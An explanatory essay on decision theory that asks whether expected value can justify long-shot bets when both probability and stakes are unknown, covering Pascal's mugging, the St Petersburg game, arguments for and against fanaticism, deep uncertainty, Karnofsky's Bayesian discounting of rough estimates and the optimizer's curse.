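# Can expected value justify large speculative benefits when both the odds and the stakes are unknown?

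## The question and the concepts it needs

Expected value is the standard tool for comparing options whose results are uncertain. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The usual advice is to take the option with the highest expected value. Because each value is multiplied by its probability, a large enough benefit can make up for any odds, however long. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about that consequence for three centuries. The argument gets harder when both the probability and the size of the benefit are guesses.

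The standard illustration is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger stops the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger proposes a deal instead, in which Pascal hands over his wallet now and gets back more than its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that a stranger would keep such a promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly still refuses, because a stranger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100.

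The mugger then stops offering money and claims magical powers to grant any finite amount of happy life. Pressed for a number, Pascal gives odds of one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that the powers exist, and one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that they exist and the mugger will use them as promised. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be an even bargain, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

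10¹⁸ days × 1/10¹⁶ = 100 days

Pascal gives up one day, so his expected net gain is 99 days. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

### Value, utility and attitudes to risk

In general, if an option can lead to outcomes worth v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

The philosopher Petra Kosonen applies the formula to charities in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. In her example, one charity saves a single life for certain. Another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and will otherwise save nobody. The second saves 10 lives in expectation, so it ranks higher, and many people would accept that. But a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives also saves 10 in expectation, so it too outranks the first. Choices like this are between a safe bet, which brings a modest benefit for certain,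 and a long shot, which has a very small probability of bringing a vast benefit. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, asks how much one should give up for such a long shot. Fanaticism is the view that it is worth giving up any finite amount if the possible gain is large enough.

Besides the formula, the mugger's argument needs an assumption about Pascal's attitude to risk. The value of an outcome is how good it is, while its utility is the number a person attaches to it when weighing risks. Utility need not be proportional to value. A risk-neutral person treats the two as proportional, so saving twice as many lives has twice the utility. Orthodox decision theory requires only that a person's choices maximise the expectation of some utility function, and it leaves the shape of that function largely open.

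Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. The certain rescue then has a utility of 1, while a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected utility of about 0.32, so the person prefers the certain rescue. This choice is consistent with expected utility theory, even though the gamble has the higher expected value. But this kind of risk aversion doesn't defeat the mugger. If Pascal took the square root of happy days, the break-even promise would rise from 10¹⁶ days to 10³², and the mugger could promise more. Within expected utility theory, a small enough probability is grounds to reject every promise only if utility is bounded, meaning that it never passes some finite limit. Bostrom's Pascal can use neither response, because he declares that his utility function is unbounded and that he is not averse to risk.

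One common defence of the requirement to maximise expected utility appeals to money pumps, which are series of choices that each fit a person's preferences but together leave that person worse off than an available alternative. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each exchange. After three trades, this person has the original fruit and three fewer pennies. Rival rules for handling risk often face this objection. People who give unlimited weight to long shots also face it in some infinite cases. Kosonen describes one who pays 50 dollars to keep a gamble they could have kept for free by declining every offer.

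### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's wager

The discomfort with large prizes is much older than the mugging. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game of chance in a letter, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramér simplified it to the tossing of a coin. In the modern version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets it out, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. Heads on the first flip pays 2 dollars and has a probability of 1/2; heads first on the second flip pays 4 dollars and has a probability of 1/4. The payoff doubles each time its probability halves, so every possible length of game adds exactly one dollar to the expectation:

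½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

An expected-value maximiser should therefore pay any finite fee to play, even though every possible prize is finite and the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than 4 dollars.

The infinity comes entirely from prizes that almost no player will ever see. If the bank can pay no more than 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion, the game is worth just 31 dollars. Some writers dismiss the puzzle for this reason, since no bank has unlimited funds. But, as the encyclopedia's entry reports, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answer that the trouble is contagious: anyone who gives the slightest credence to a bank's promise to pay in full must still assign the offer an infinite expected value. (A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability.)

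Cramér's solution was to separate money from its usefulness. If usefulness grows as the square root of the sum won, then Cramér's version of the game, whose prizes start at one coin, is worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, reached a similar answer in 1738 using a logarithm instead of the square root. Both proposals give the original game a finite value, but a game whose prizes grow fast enough still has infinite expected usefulness.

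The real Pascal had already put an infinite prize into a decision. Pascal's wager is an argument for living as a believer, or at least trying to become one. If God exists, the reward for wagering on God is infinite, and every other outcome is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* lays out the reasoning with p for the probability that God exists and f for whatever finite value wagering has if God does not:

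Expected utility of wagering for God = ∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

The answer is the same for any p above zero, whether a half or one in a quadrillion, because the prize is infinite. But the infinite prize also makes the argument useless as a guide to action. Other gods might offer infinite rewards for incompatible kinds of worship. A person who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager halves their chance of the prize, but their expected value is still infinite. Even someone who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger has some chance of ending up a believer, so their expected value is infinite too.

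The mugging was designed to avoid those replies. When Pascal wonders whether infinite values might be confused, the mugger answers that nothing on offer is infinite. Finite quantities can be ranked, so a toss-up between paying and refusing has only half the expected gain of paying. But with finite values, the probability matters. If Pascal had said one in 10¹⁹, the same promise would have been worth a tenth of a day, less than the wallet. The mugger would have had to raise the offer, and Pascal could have asked whether the larger offer deserved the same credence as the smaller. The wager has finite versions too, so its contrast with the mugging is not absolute. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, consider the wager with finite utilities and with probabilities that are extremely low, imprecise or undefined.

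Bostrom took the puzzle's name from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier version uses a threat instead of a promise. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. This number takes only six characters to write because the arrows stand for repeated operations. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

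Yudkowsky's worry concerns priors, the probabilities a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. A prior of one in a million, followed by evidence a thousand times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, yields a probability of about one in a thousand. In the mugging, the final probability depends almost entirely on the prior, because the stranger's word is very weak evidence. If a hypothesis loses prior probability only as its shortest description gets longer, a few extra symbols can increase the stakes by a far larger factor than they reduce the probability. The old reply to the wager, that rival gods cancel out, also looks weaker against finite threats. For every stranger who would kill if refused, there may be another who would kill if paid, but unless their probabilities match exactly, a tiny difference remains and is multiplied by the huge stakes. Yudkowsky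 offered no solution, but he would rather doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay.

### Small probabilities and Pascalian ones

People often act on very small probabilities, which are not suspect in themselves. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples at around one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one in a million flights end in a fatal crash because of such a failure. Airlines still fly aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots practise for the emergency in simulators and plan for it before take-off. Astronomers track asteroids even though the post puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

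American law requires rocket companies to prepare for even less likely losses, and nobody regards this as a philosophical trick. Under the eCFR's *Title 14*, the federal rules on aerospace, a company launching a rocket must insure against harm to outsiders or show that it can pay for it in another way. The regulator bases the required amount on the largest loss with a probability of at least one in ten million, and caps it at the lesser of 500 million dollars and what the insurance market will cover at reasonable cost.

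These precautions show that "the probability is tiny" cannot be a complete objection. They do not prove that expected value is the right rule, since a cautious person may insure for other reasons. The probability of an engine failure can be estimated from evidence, because investigators can count failures across millions of flights a year and engineers can test the parts. Asteroid impacts are too rare to count in that way within a lifetime, but they leave craters, and telescopes can follow the objects that might cause the next one. Pascal has no such evidence for the one in 10 quadrillion he gives the mugger's magic, and he chose that number only because he was reluctant to say zero.

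A reply to the forum post defines a probability as Pascalian when it lacks robust support and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. By this definition, a well-modelled one-in-a-trillion chance that an asteroid-tracking programme averts extinction would not be Pascalian. The post's author agrees that weak support matters, but would build all the doubt into the estimate and then take the result at face value. Others think some estimates are too poorly founded to use in an expected value calculation at all.

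### When the benefit is unknown as well

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) starts from a classification of choices by how much the chooser knows, which R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. Under certainty, each action has one known result. Under risk, each action has several possible results with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. This classification deals only with probabilities, but for speculative benefits one also has to ask what is known about the stakes.

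In rocket insurance, the probability of a loss is small, but it is based on a model, and the losses can be priced. Expected value is best supported in this kind of case, and any disagreement about using it is about attitudes to risk.

With a magician's coin, by contrast, the probability of heads is unknown because the coin may be fair, biased or two-headed, but a correct call pays exactly one dollar. Sometimes the payoffs alone are enough to decide such a bet. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on the wager, a bettor receives an extra dollar for choosing heads, win or lose, so heads can never do worse than tails. Otherwise the bettor needs a probability, and it is dangerous to assume even odds just because the probability is unknown. A lottery ticket either wins or does not, but its chance of winning is not one half.

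Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund research that might, decades later, help prevent a catastrophe. It does not know the chance that its grant will make the difference, or how many people would benefit, how much, or for how long. If its guesses at the probability and the benefit could each be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, its highest defensible estimate of the expected benefit is a trillion times its lowest. Even Bostrom's Pascal knows more about the stakes, because the mugger names the prize and Pascal knows what a happy day is worth.

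Analysts use the term deep uncertainty for situations like the foundation's. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies it where experts or those affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and a speculative benefit can easily involve all three. Deep uncertainty also comes in degrees. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest including cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure. The most extreme cases involve possibilities that nobody has yet thought of.

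A defender of expected value can treat an unknown benefit as a spread of possible sizes, each with its own credence, and apply the formula as before. But the answer then depends heavily on the shape of the spread. Human height has a thin tail. No adult is ten times as tall as the average, so misjudging how common very tall people are barely affects the mean. In a spread with a heavy tail, extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average, or even to leave it without a finite value. Suppose that each time the benefit grows tenfold, the chance of a benefit at least that large falls tenfold. Benefits of 100 to 1,000 lives then add as much to the average as benefits of one million to ten million, and so does every tenfold band above them. The average grows with each added band, so it depends on where the bands stop, which is usually the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

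## The view that long odds never disqualify a large enough benefit

Fanaticism has an exact definition. Take any finite benefit x, however large, and any probability p above zero, however small. According to fanaticism, there is always some finite benefit y for which

a probability p of getting y is better than getting x for certain.

The definition requires that a large enough y exist for any given x and p, but it doesn't specify how large. Fanaticism is also a weaker claim than the claim that one should maximise expected value. Pascal would still be a fanatic if he maximised the expected square root of the number of happy days. A matching thesis covers losses, and many people find it less strange, perhaps because they act on mild versions of it. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) describes a woman with a cough that is very probably an allergy. She misses her mother's birthday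 party because there is a small chance that she would give her grandfather Covid.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* starts from a harder case. A donor can give 2,000 dollars to either of two charities. One would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, in the hope that positronium computers could one day run blissful minds indefinitely. The chance that this donation makes the difference might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. In Wilkinson's version, success would create infinitely many lives, but a fanatic would also choose the research for a large enough finite number.

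If there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, expected value maximisation implies fanaticism, because however small the probability p, a chance p of a benefit worth more than x/p has a higher expected value than a certain benefit worth x. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks expected value maximisation goes wrong when the odds are long. Wilkinson suspects that even the few defenders of fanatical choices mostly accept them only because expected value theory requires it. A better argument needs premises that a doubter might already accept.

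This view also has to overcome a strong feeling that its conclusion is absurd, and Wilkinson gives reasons to distrust that feeling. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a 1% chance as zero are unlikely to judge a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ well. But these experiments only weaken the evidence against fanaticism, without providing any for it.

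### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next offer is 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. After n trades, the ticket gives 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ.

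Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999, so each looks well worth making. But the chance falls to a half after about 693 trades and to one in a thousand after about 6,900. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, with a chance below 1 in 10²¹ of getting them. The person has given up a certain year of life and is almost certain to die that night.

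Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to rank prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, and that all three are unattractive. On a reckless theory, the whole series of trades is worth making; recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, at least one trade is not worth making, because no increase in the size of some payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, each trade is worth making but the series is not, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

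There is no fourth possibility, because a theory that is not timid must be reckless if "better than" is transitive. If a theory is not timid, then on some standard of what counts as a slight fall in probability, a large enough increase in the payoff can outweigh any slight fall. Such trades can be repeated, starting from any sure benefit. If a slight fall is always 0.1%, the probability drops below any positive number after finitely many trades. Even if the permitted falls get smaller and smaller, the probability need not stall just above, say, one in a thousand, because Beckstead and Thomas require every probability to have some numbers on both sides that count as close to it. One trade can therefore take the probability down to one in a thousand, and another can take it lower. By transitivity, the final long shot is better than the original sure benefit. Since this argument works for any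 sure benefit and any final probability, the theory is reckless.

This trilemma doesn't favour fanaticism by itself. Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness and timidity implausible too, and an opponent of fanaticism can simply refuse one of the devil's trades. But they also give an argument that makes refusing more awkward. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Now change the mechanism so that, when triggered, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That is surely an improvement. Change it again, to 100,000 lives and 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who says that no number of lives at 9.9% is better than 1,000 lives at 10% must say that at least one of these changes was not an improvement, even though each multiplied the lives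 saved by ten in 99% of winning cases and saved one fewer life in the rest.

Wilkinson still expects some readers to consider timidity a minor drawback, and so adds a dilemma. It relies on scale independence, the principle that the ranking of two prospects should not change if every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose someone thinks that no prize at odds of one in a billion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. They might still think that a large enough prize at those odds would be better than some smaller sure benefit, such as saving one life. But multiplying every value in that comparison by 1,000 makes the sure benefit 1,000 lives, and their ranking changes, which violates scale independence. If they instead think that no prize at those odds is better than any sure benefit, however small, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there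 must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower is better than any benefit at the higher. A trivial benefit at the higher probability would then be at least as good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives at the lower, even if the difference between the probabilities were imperceptible.

People who believe utility is bounded will reject scale independence, because their attitude to risk depends on how much is at stake.

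### From scattered benefits to one vast long shot

The argument that Tarsney finds most compelling, though in the end unpersuasive, starts from individual people's chances. Its central premise, called Anteriority, is that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same probability of each kind of life, including the same probability of never existing. The reasoning is that if nobody's own chances differ between two options, nothing makes one better than the other.

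The argument also needs transitivity and two other premises. One is that if an outcome is worse than another, adding enough people with good lives to it can make it the better of the two. The other is that one prospect is better than another if every one of its possible outcomes is better than all of the other's.

Let B be the world as it would otherwise be, and let G, the safe bet, be B plus some sure benefit. Suppose that B with 1,000 extra happy people would be better than G. Imagine a lottery with a million equally likely numbers, and a separate group of 1,000 possible people for each number.

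| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered prospect | B + group 1 | B + group 2 | B + group 3 | … | B + group 1,000,000 |
| Concentrated prospect | B + all groups | B | B | … | B |

Whichever number comes up, the scattered prospect results in B plus 1,000 happy people, so it is better than G for certain. Both the scattered and the concentrated prospect give each of the billion possible people a one-in-a-million chance of existing, so by Anteriority they are equally good. By transitivity, the concentrated prospect is also better than G, even though it has a 999,999-in-a-million chance of adding nothing to B. A lottery with 10¹⁰⁰ numbers would give the same result at far longer odds, and none of the premises involves expected value.

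The premise about adding people is compatible with many views of value, including some on which each extra person adds much less than the last. But some philosophers think that worlds with different numbers of people can't be compared, and others think that no number of happy lives makes up for certain kinds of suffering. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* avoids the issue with a related argument about rescues, in which no new people are created.

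A volcano threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and the other with four. A rescue captain is certain to reach the small island if she goes there, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose the captain has lost the address book, so that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Going there gives each person a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. Trying for the large island gives each of them 1/3 × 4/5, or 4/15. Everyone has a better chance if the captain tries for the large island, so that seems the better choice. If saving one person is as good as saving another, finding the address book shouldn't change this. In general, with n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, the large island is the better choice whenever p × m is greater than n, which is true for any p above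 zero if m is large enough.

### Contradictions in infinite cases

Tarsney's main objection is that Anteriority and its companion premises contradict each other when prospects can have infinitely many possible outcomes. The proof also assumes that adding enough people with bad lives can make any outcome worse.

Someone flips a coin until it lands heads. A first group of people will have good lives if the game ends on the first flip and bad lives if it continues, each with a probability of 1/2. A second group will exist only if the game reaches the second flip. They will have good lives if it ends there and bad lives if it continues, each with a probability of 1/4. Later groups follow the same pattern, and each is large enough, or would have good enough lives, for its good lives to outweigh the bad lives of all earlier groups. Wherever the game ends, the world is better than it would have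 been without any of these people.

If the good and bad lives of every group are swapped, then with suitable numbers the world is worse wherever the game ends, so the original prospect must be better than the swapped one. But every possible person has the same chances in both. Each person in the first group has a one-half chance of a good life and a one-half chance of a bad one, each person in the second has a one-quarter chance of each, and so on. By Anteriority, the two prospects are therefore equally good.

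Russell found a similar problem in two other arguments for fanaticism, one by Beckstead and Thomas and one by Wilkinson, which rest on the idea that distant events nobody can affect should not influence a choice. Under separability, one general form of this idea, a prospect that is better than another stays better when the same distant prospect is added to both. Suppose a lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

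But X and Y can be linked by an extra coin flip. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, and together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W. The pair of Ws also creates exactly twice as many lives as W, so it has to be better than a pair with exactly the same results.

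Wilkinson's argument relies on a different principle. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a long shot while uncertain about life in the ancient Indus Valley, yet know that any discovery about that history would remove the preference. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational. Russell proves that fanatics have the same problem, given stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Fanatics can prefer one gamble like the St Petersburg game to another while knowing that they will stop preferring it once they learn its prize, whatever that prize is. This also exposes them to a money pump.

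Fanatics can reply that their arguments don't need infinitely many outcomes. The lottery had a million numbers, and the sea around the large island was either calm or stormy. If the premises are restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes, these contradictions disappear and the case for fanaticism remains. Russell confirms that separability, restricted in this way, is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism with one further assumption about trading off value between places. But Russell doubts there is a good reason for the restriction. If distant events are irrelevant because they are the same whatever one does, they are just as irrelevant when they have infinitely many possible outcomes.

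Kowalczyk defends the restriction by comparing it to Galileo's puzzle about counting. The square numbers can be paired one to one with the whole numbers, which suggests that there are equally many of each, but the squares are only some of the whole numbers, so there also seem to be fewer of them. Nobody concludes from this that counting finite collections rests on a mistake. Perhaps "better" also has several equally good extensions to infinite cases, and fanaticism is true on all of them.

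The comparison is a fair reply to the charge that a contradiction in infinite cases discredits a principle in all cases. The restriction still has a practical drawback. If a funder sets no upper limit on how many people a project might help, the prospect has infinitely many possible outcomes, and the restricted premises don't apply to it.

### The spacecraft

Restricting Anteriority to finite cases doesn't help if the principle is wrong about those too, and it seems to be wrong in one of Tarsney's examples. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years. Humanity can build only one spacecraft to take a few people to another star, and must choose between two drives. Drive 1 works only if a certain theory of physics is true, and Drive 2 works only if a rival, equally likely theory is true. If the theory behind Drive 1 is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains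 millions of other civilisations, too far away for humans ever to meet. If the theory behind Drive 2 is true, humans are very probably alone.

The choice makes no difference to any individual's chances of any kind of life, so by Anteriority the drives are equally good. But Drive 1 leaves about an even chance that the universe ends up without intelligent life, whereas with Drive 2 intelligent life almost certainly continues somewhere. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer Drive 2, even if it means a small extra tax on everyone alive.

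The two drives resemble the two prospects in the lottery. Drive 2 spreads the good outcomes across both possibilities, while Drive 1 concentrates them in one. People who want to be confident of at least a tolerable outcome have a reason to care about this difference, and the same concern makes them uneasy about long shots. Kowalczyk's captain might share that concern and want to be sure of saving somebody.

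A defender of Anteriority can answer that Drive 2 improves nobody's chances, so it is hard to say for whose sake one should choose it. Tarsney responds that this way of comparing options depends on the dubious assumption that there is a morally important fact about which person in one possible world is the same individual as a person in another. Tarsney doesn't expect everyone to agree. Those who do prefer Drive 2 have a reason to reject Anteriority, but not necessarily to reject fanaticism, because they could choose Drive 2 by putting a high value on the survival of intelligent life and still maximise expected value.

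### Muggers and moonshots

A fanatic seems bound to pay Pascal's mugger. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues otherwise by comparing two offers. In the first, a shifty man asks for some pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, called Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. For the same pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Even if both offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, and thinks many people would do the same.

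Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely, Kaczmarek argues, but it fits what people already believe about the world, whereas the spell could work only if those beliefs were badly wrong. Kaczmarek calls an outcome outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world that together receive a tiny share of a person's credence. Kaczmarek concludes that fanatics may ignore outlandish outcomes, so they need not pay the mugger, but they must still weigh ordinary long shots like the warlord's offer by their expected value.

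Suppose two outlandish bets are equally unlikely to win, but one has a prize twice as large. Kaczmarek admits that a person free to ignore either outcome could ignore only the larger prize and take the worse bet. This problem goes away if rationality requires people to ignore all outlandish outcomes, but then anyone who pays the mugger is irrational, and Kaczmarek is reluctant to accept that conclusion.

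The exemption also narrows fanaticism in practice, because the original definition covers every probability above zero, including the probability that a spell works. But the exemption is hard to apply to speculative research. Positronium minds could exist only in a universe with a structure that ours probably doesn't have. Whether they are more like snow in Los Angeles or the spell depends on how small a share of credence counts as tiny.

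### When the probability is not a single number

All these arguments use a precise probability for the long shot. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence may support only a range of probabilities, and Kowalczyk considers a rule that counts one option as better only if it is better at every probability in the range. Suppose one person lives on the small island, and the chance of reaching the large one is somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. If more than a million people live on the large island, heading for it is better throughout the range, and the argument for fanaticism still works.

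Now suppose the evidence rules out zero but no other probability below one in a thousand. A trillion people on the large island are no longer enough, because the probability could be below one in a trillion. No other finite number is enough either. The argument therefore works only if the true probability is known to be at least some fixed number above zero.

Even a narrow margin of error can leave a fanatic unsure what to do. In another of Kowalczyk's examples, a reliable expert reports that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so a fanatic can't tell whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain.

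Fanaticism implies only that, for any given probability, some benefit would be large enough to justify taking the chance. The foundation considering speculative research can't choose the size of its benefit to suit the odds. It would have to establish a lowest credible probability of success and show that the actual benefit is large enough at that probability, and the arguments for fanaticism do neither.

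## The view that large, weakly supported estimates should be scaled down

The arguments for fanaticism take the odds and the size of the benefit as given. Another response to long shots is to ask how much weight those numbers deserve as evidence. Holden Karnofsky set out this view in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a blog post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He criticised donors who multiply several rough guesses and treat the product as a charity's expected value. He argued that the product is only a noisy estimate of the expected value, so donors should combine it with a prior and give it less weight the noisier it is.

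Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that the same money would save two lives if spent on medical research. If they took the guess literally, they would let the child drown.

Karnofsky's clearest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate deals with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. That method gives the first restaurant a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97, and the second about 4.70.

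### Why a larger claim can count for less

Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used two bell curves (normal distributions) instead. One is the prior, which describes how much good actions of this kind usually do. The other describes how far the estimate might be from the truth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.)

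Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an action is worth X, but so roughly that the true figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error has a standard deviation of X. The prior then has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X²:

Adjusted value = (1 × 0 + 1/X² × X) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²)

The table compares this with a cruder precaution, which is to assume a 99.99% chance that the action is worth nothing.

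| Estimate X | Adjusted value X/(1 + X²) | Value with a 99.99% chance of being worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The crude precaution divides every estimate by 10,000, so a mugger can overcome it by promising 10,000 times as much. Under Karnofsky's formula, a promise ten times as large gets about a hundredth of the weight, so raising the offer beyond X = 1 weakens the mugger's case. Karnofsky thinks this matches the common-sense view that a threat to harm one person should count for more than a threat to harm 100.

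Better evidence reduces how much a large estimate should be scaled down. If ten independent analyses all put the value at 10, each with the same error as before, the adjusted value rises from 0.099 to 0.91. With 100 such analyses, it rises to 5. Karnofsky therefore gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support.

The result assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim and that the prior has a thin tail. If the error's standard deviation were always 3, the adjusted value would be X/10, and larger claims would still count for more. Under a normal prior, the probability of a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 10²³, and for 100 standard deviations it is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Anyone who adopts such a prior has therefore almost ruled out the mugger's promise before hearing it.

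Bostrom's Pascal, who put the odds at one in 10¹⁶, was far less confident than that. If he had instead started with a normal prior over the happy days an action might bring, with a generous standard deviation of a million days, his initial probability of gaining 10¹⁸ days would have had more than 10²³ zeros after the decimal point. It is hard to see how anyone's experience of life could justify that much confidence.

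### The same argument on a logarithmic scale

Karnofsky says his analysis also works on the logarithms of the quantities. Using logarithms is often more natural, since charities can differ in effectiveness by factors of ten or a hundred, but it changes the conclusion about extravagant claims.

Suppose the logarithm (to base 10) of an action's value has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical action is then worth 1 unit, and values ten times higher or lower are common. Someone estimates the value at 10ᵏ, and the error also has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, which means that the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. The prior and the estimate now have equal weights, so the adjusted exponent is halfway between 0 and k:

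10ᵏ shrinks to about 10ᵏᐟ²

This figure is the median, and the mean is a little under four times higher, whatever k is. An estimate of 100 shrinks to 10, one of a million to 1,000, and one of 10¹⁸ to 10⁹. These are large reductions, but a larger claim always has a larger adjusted value, and that value has no upper limit. A more sceptical person might assume that the error has nine times the variance of the prior. The exponent then shrinks to a tenth of its original size, and 10¹⁸ becomes about 63. Even so, the mugger can still reach any target by promising a large enough benefit.

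Karnofsky's reply to the mugger therefore depends on the thin tail of the normal prior. With a logarithmic prior, the reply works only if the error in the exponent also grows with the claim. If the claimed exponent is k and the standard deviation of its error is also k, the adjusted exponent is k/(1 + k²), which falls towards zero as k grows, so the action's estimated value ends up close to that of an ordinary action. That seems right for a mugger who is making up the number of zeros, but it is harder to defend for a researcher who has counted the people a catastrophe would kill. Under priors with still heavier tails, the expected value may not exist.

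The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, accepted the general method but denied that either kind of prior fits the mugger. He added that even real health programmes don't follow a logarithmic bell curve exactly. Some do harm, which a logarithmic scale cannot represent, and others save almost as much money as they cost, so the benefit per dollar of net cost can be arbitrarily high.

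### The optimizer's curse

High estimates deserve some suspicion even when nobody is making extravagant promises. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Errors in unbiased estimates average out to zero, but an option is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated, so the estimate for the chosen option is usually too high.

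Suppose several options are equally good, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. With three options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54, according to the figures that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces from the original paper. For n options, the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives

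Expected overestimate = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the standard bell curve, Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. With 100 options it comes to about 2.51. If a typical error is 100 lives, a donor who picks the best-looking of 100 equally good charities should expect it to save about 251 fewer lives than its estimate.

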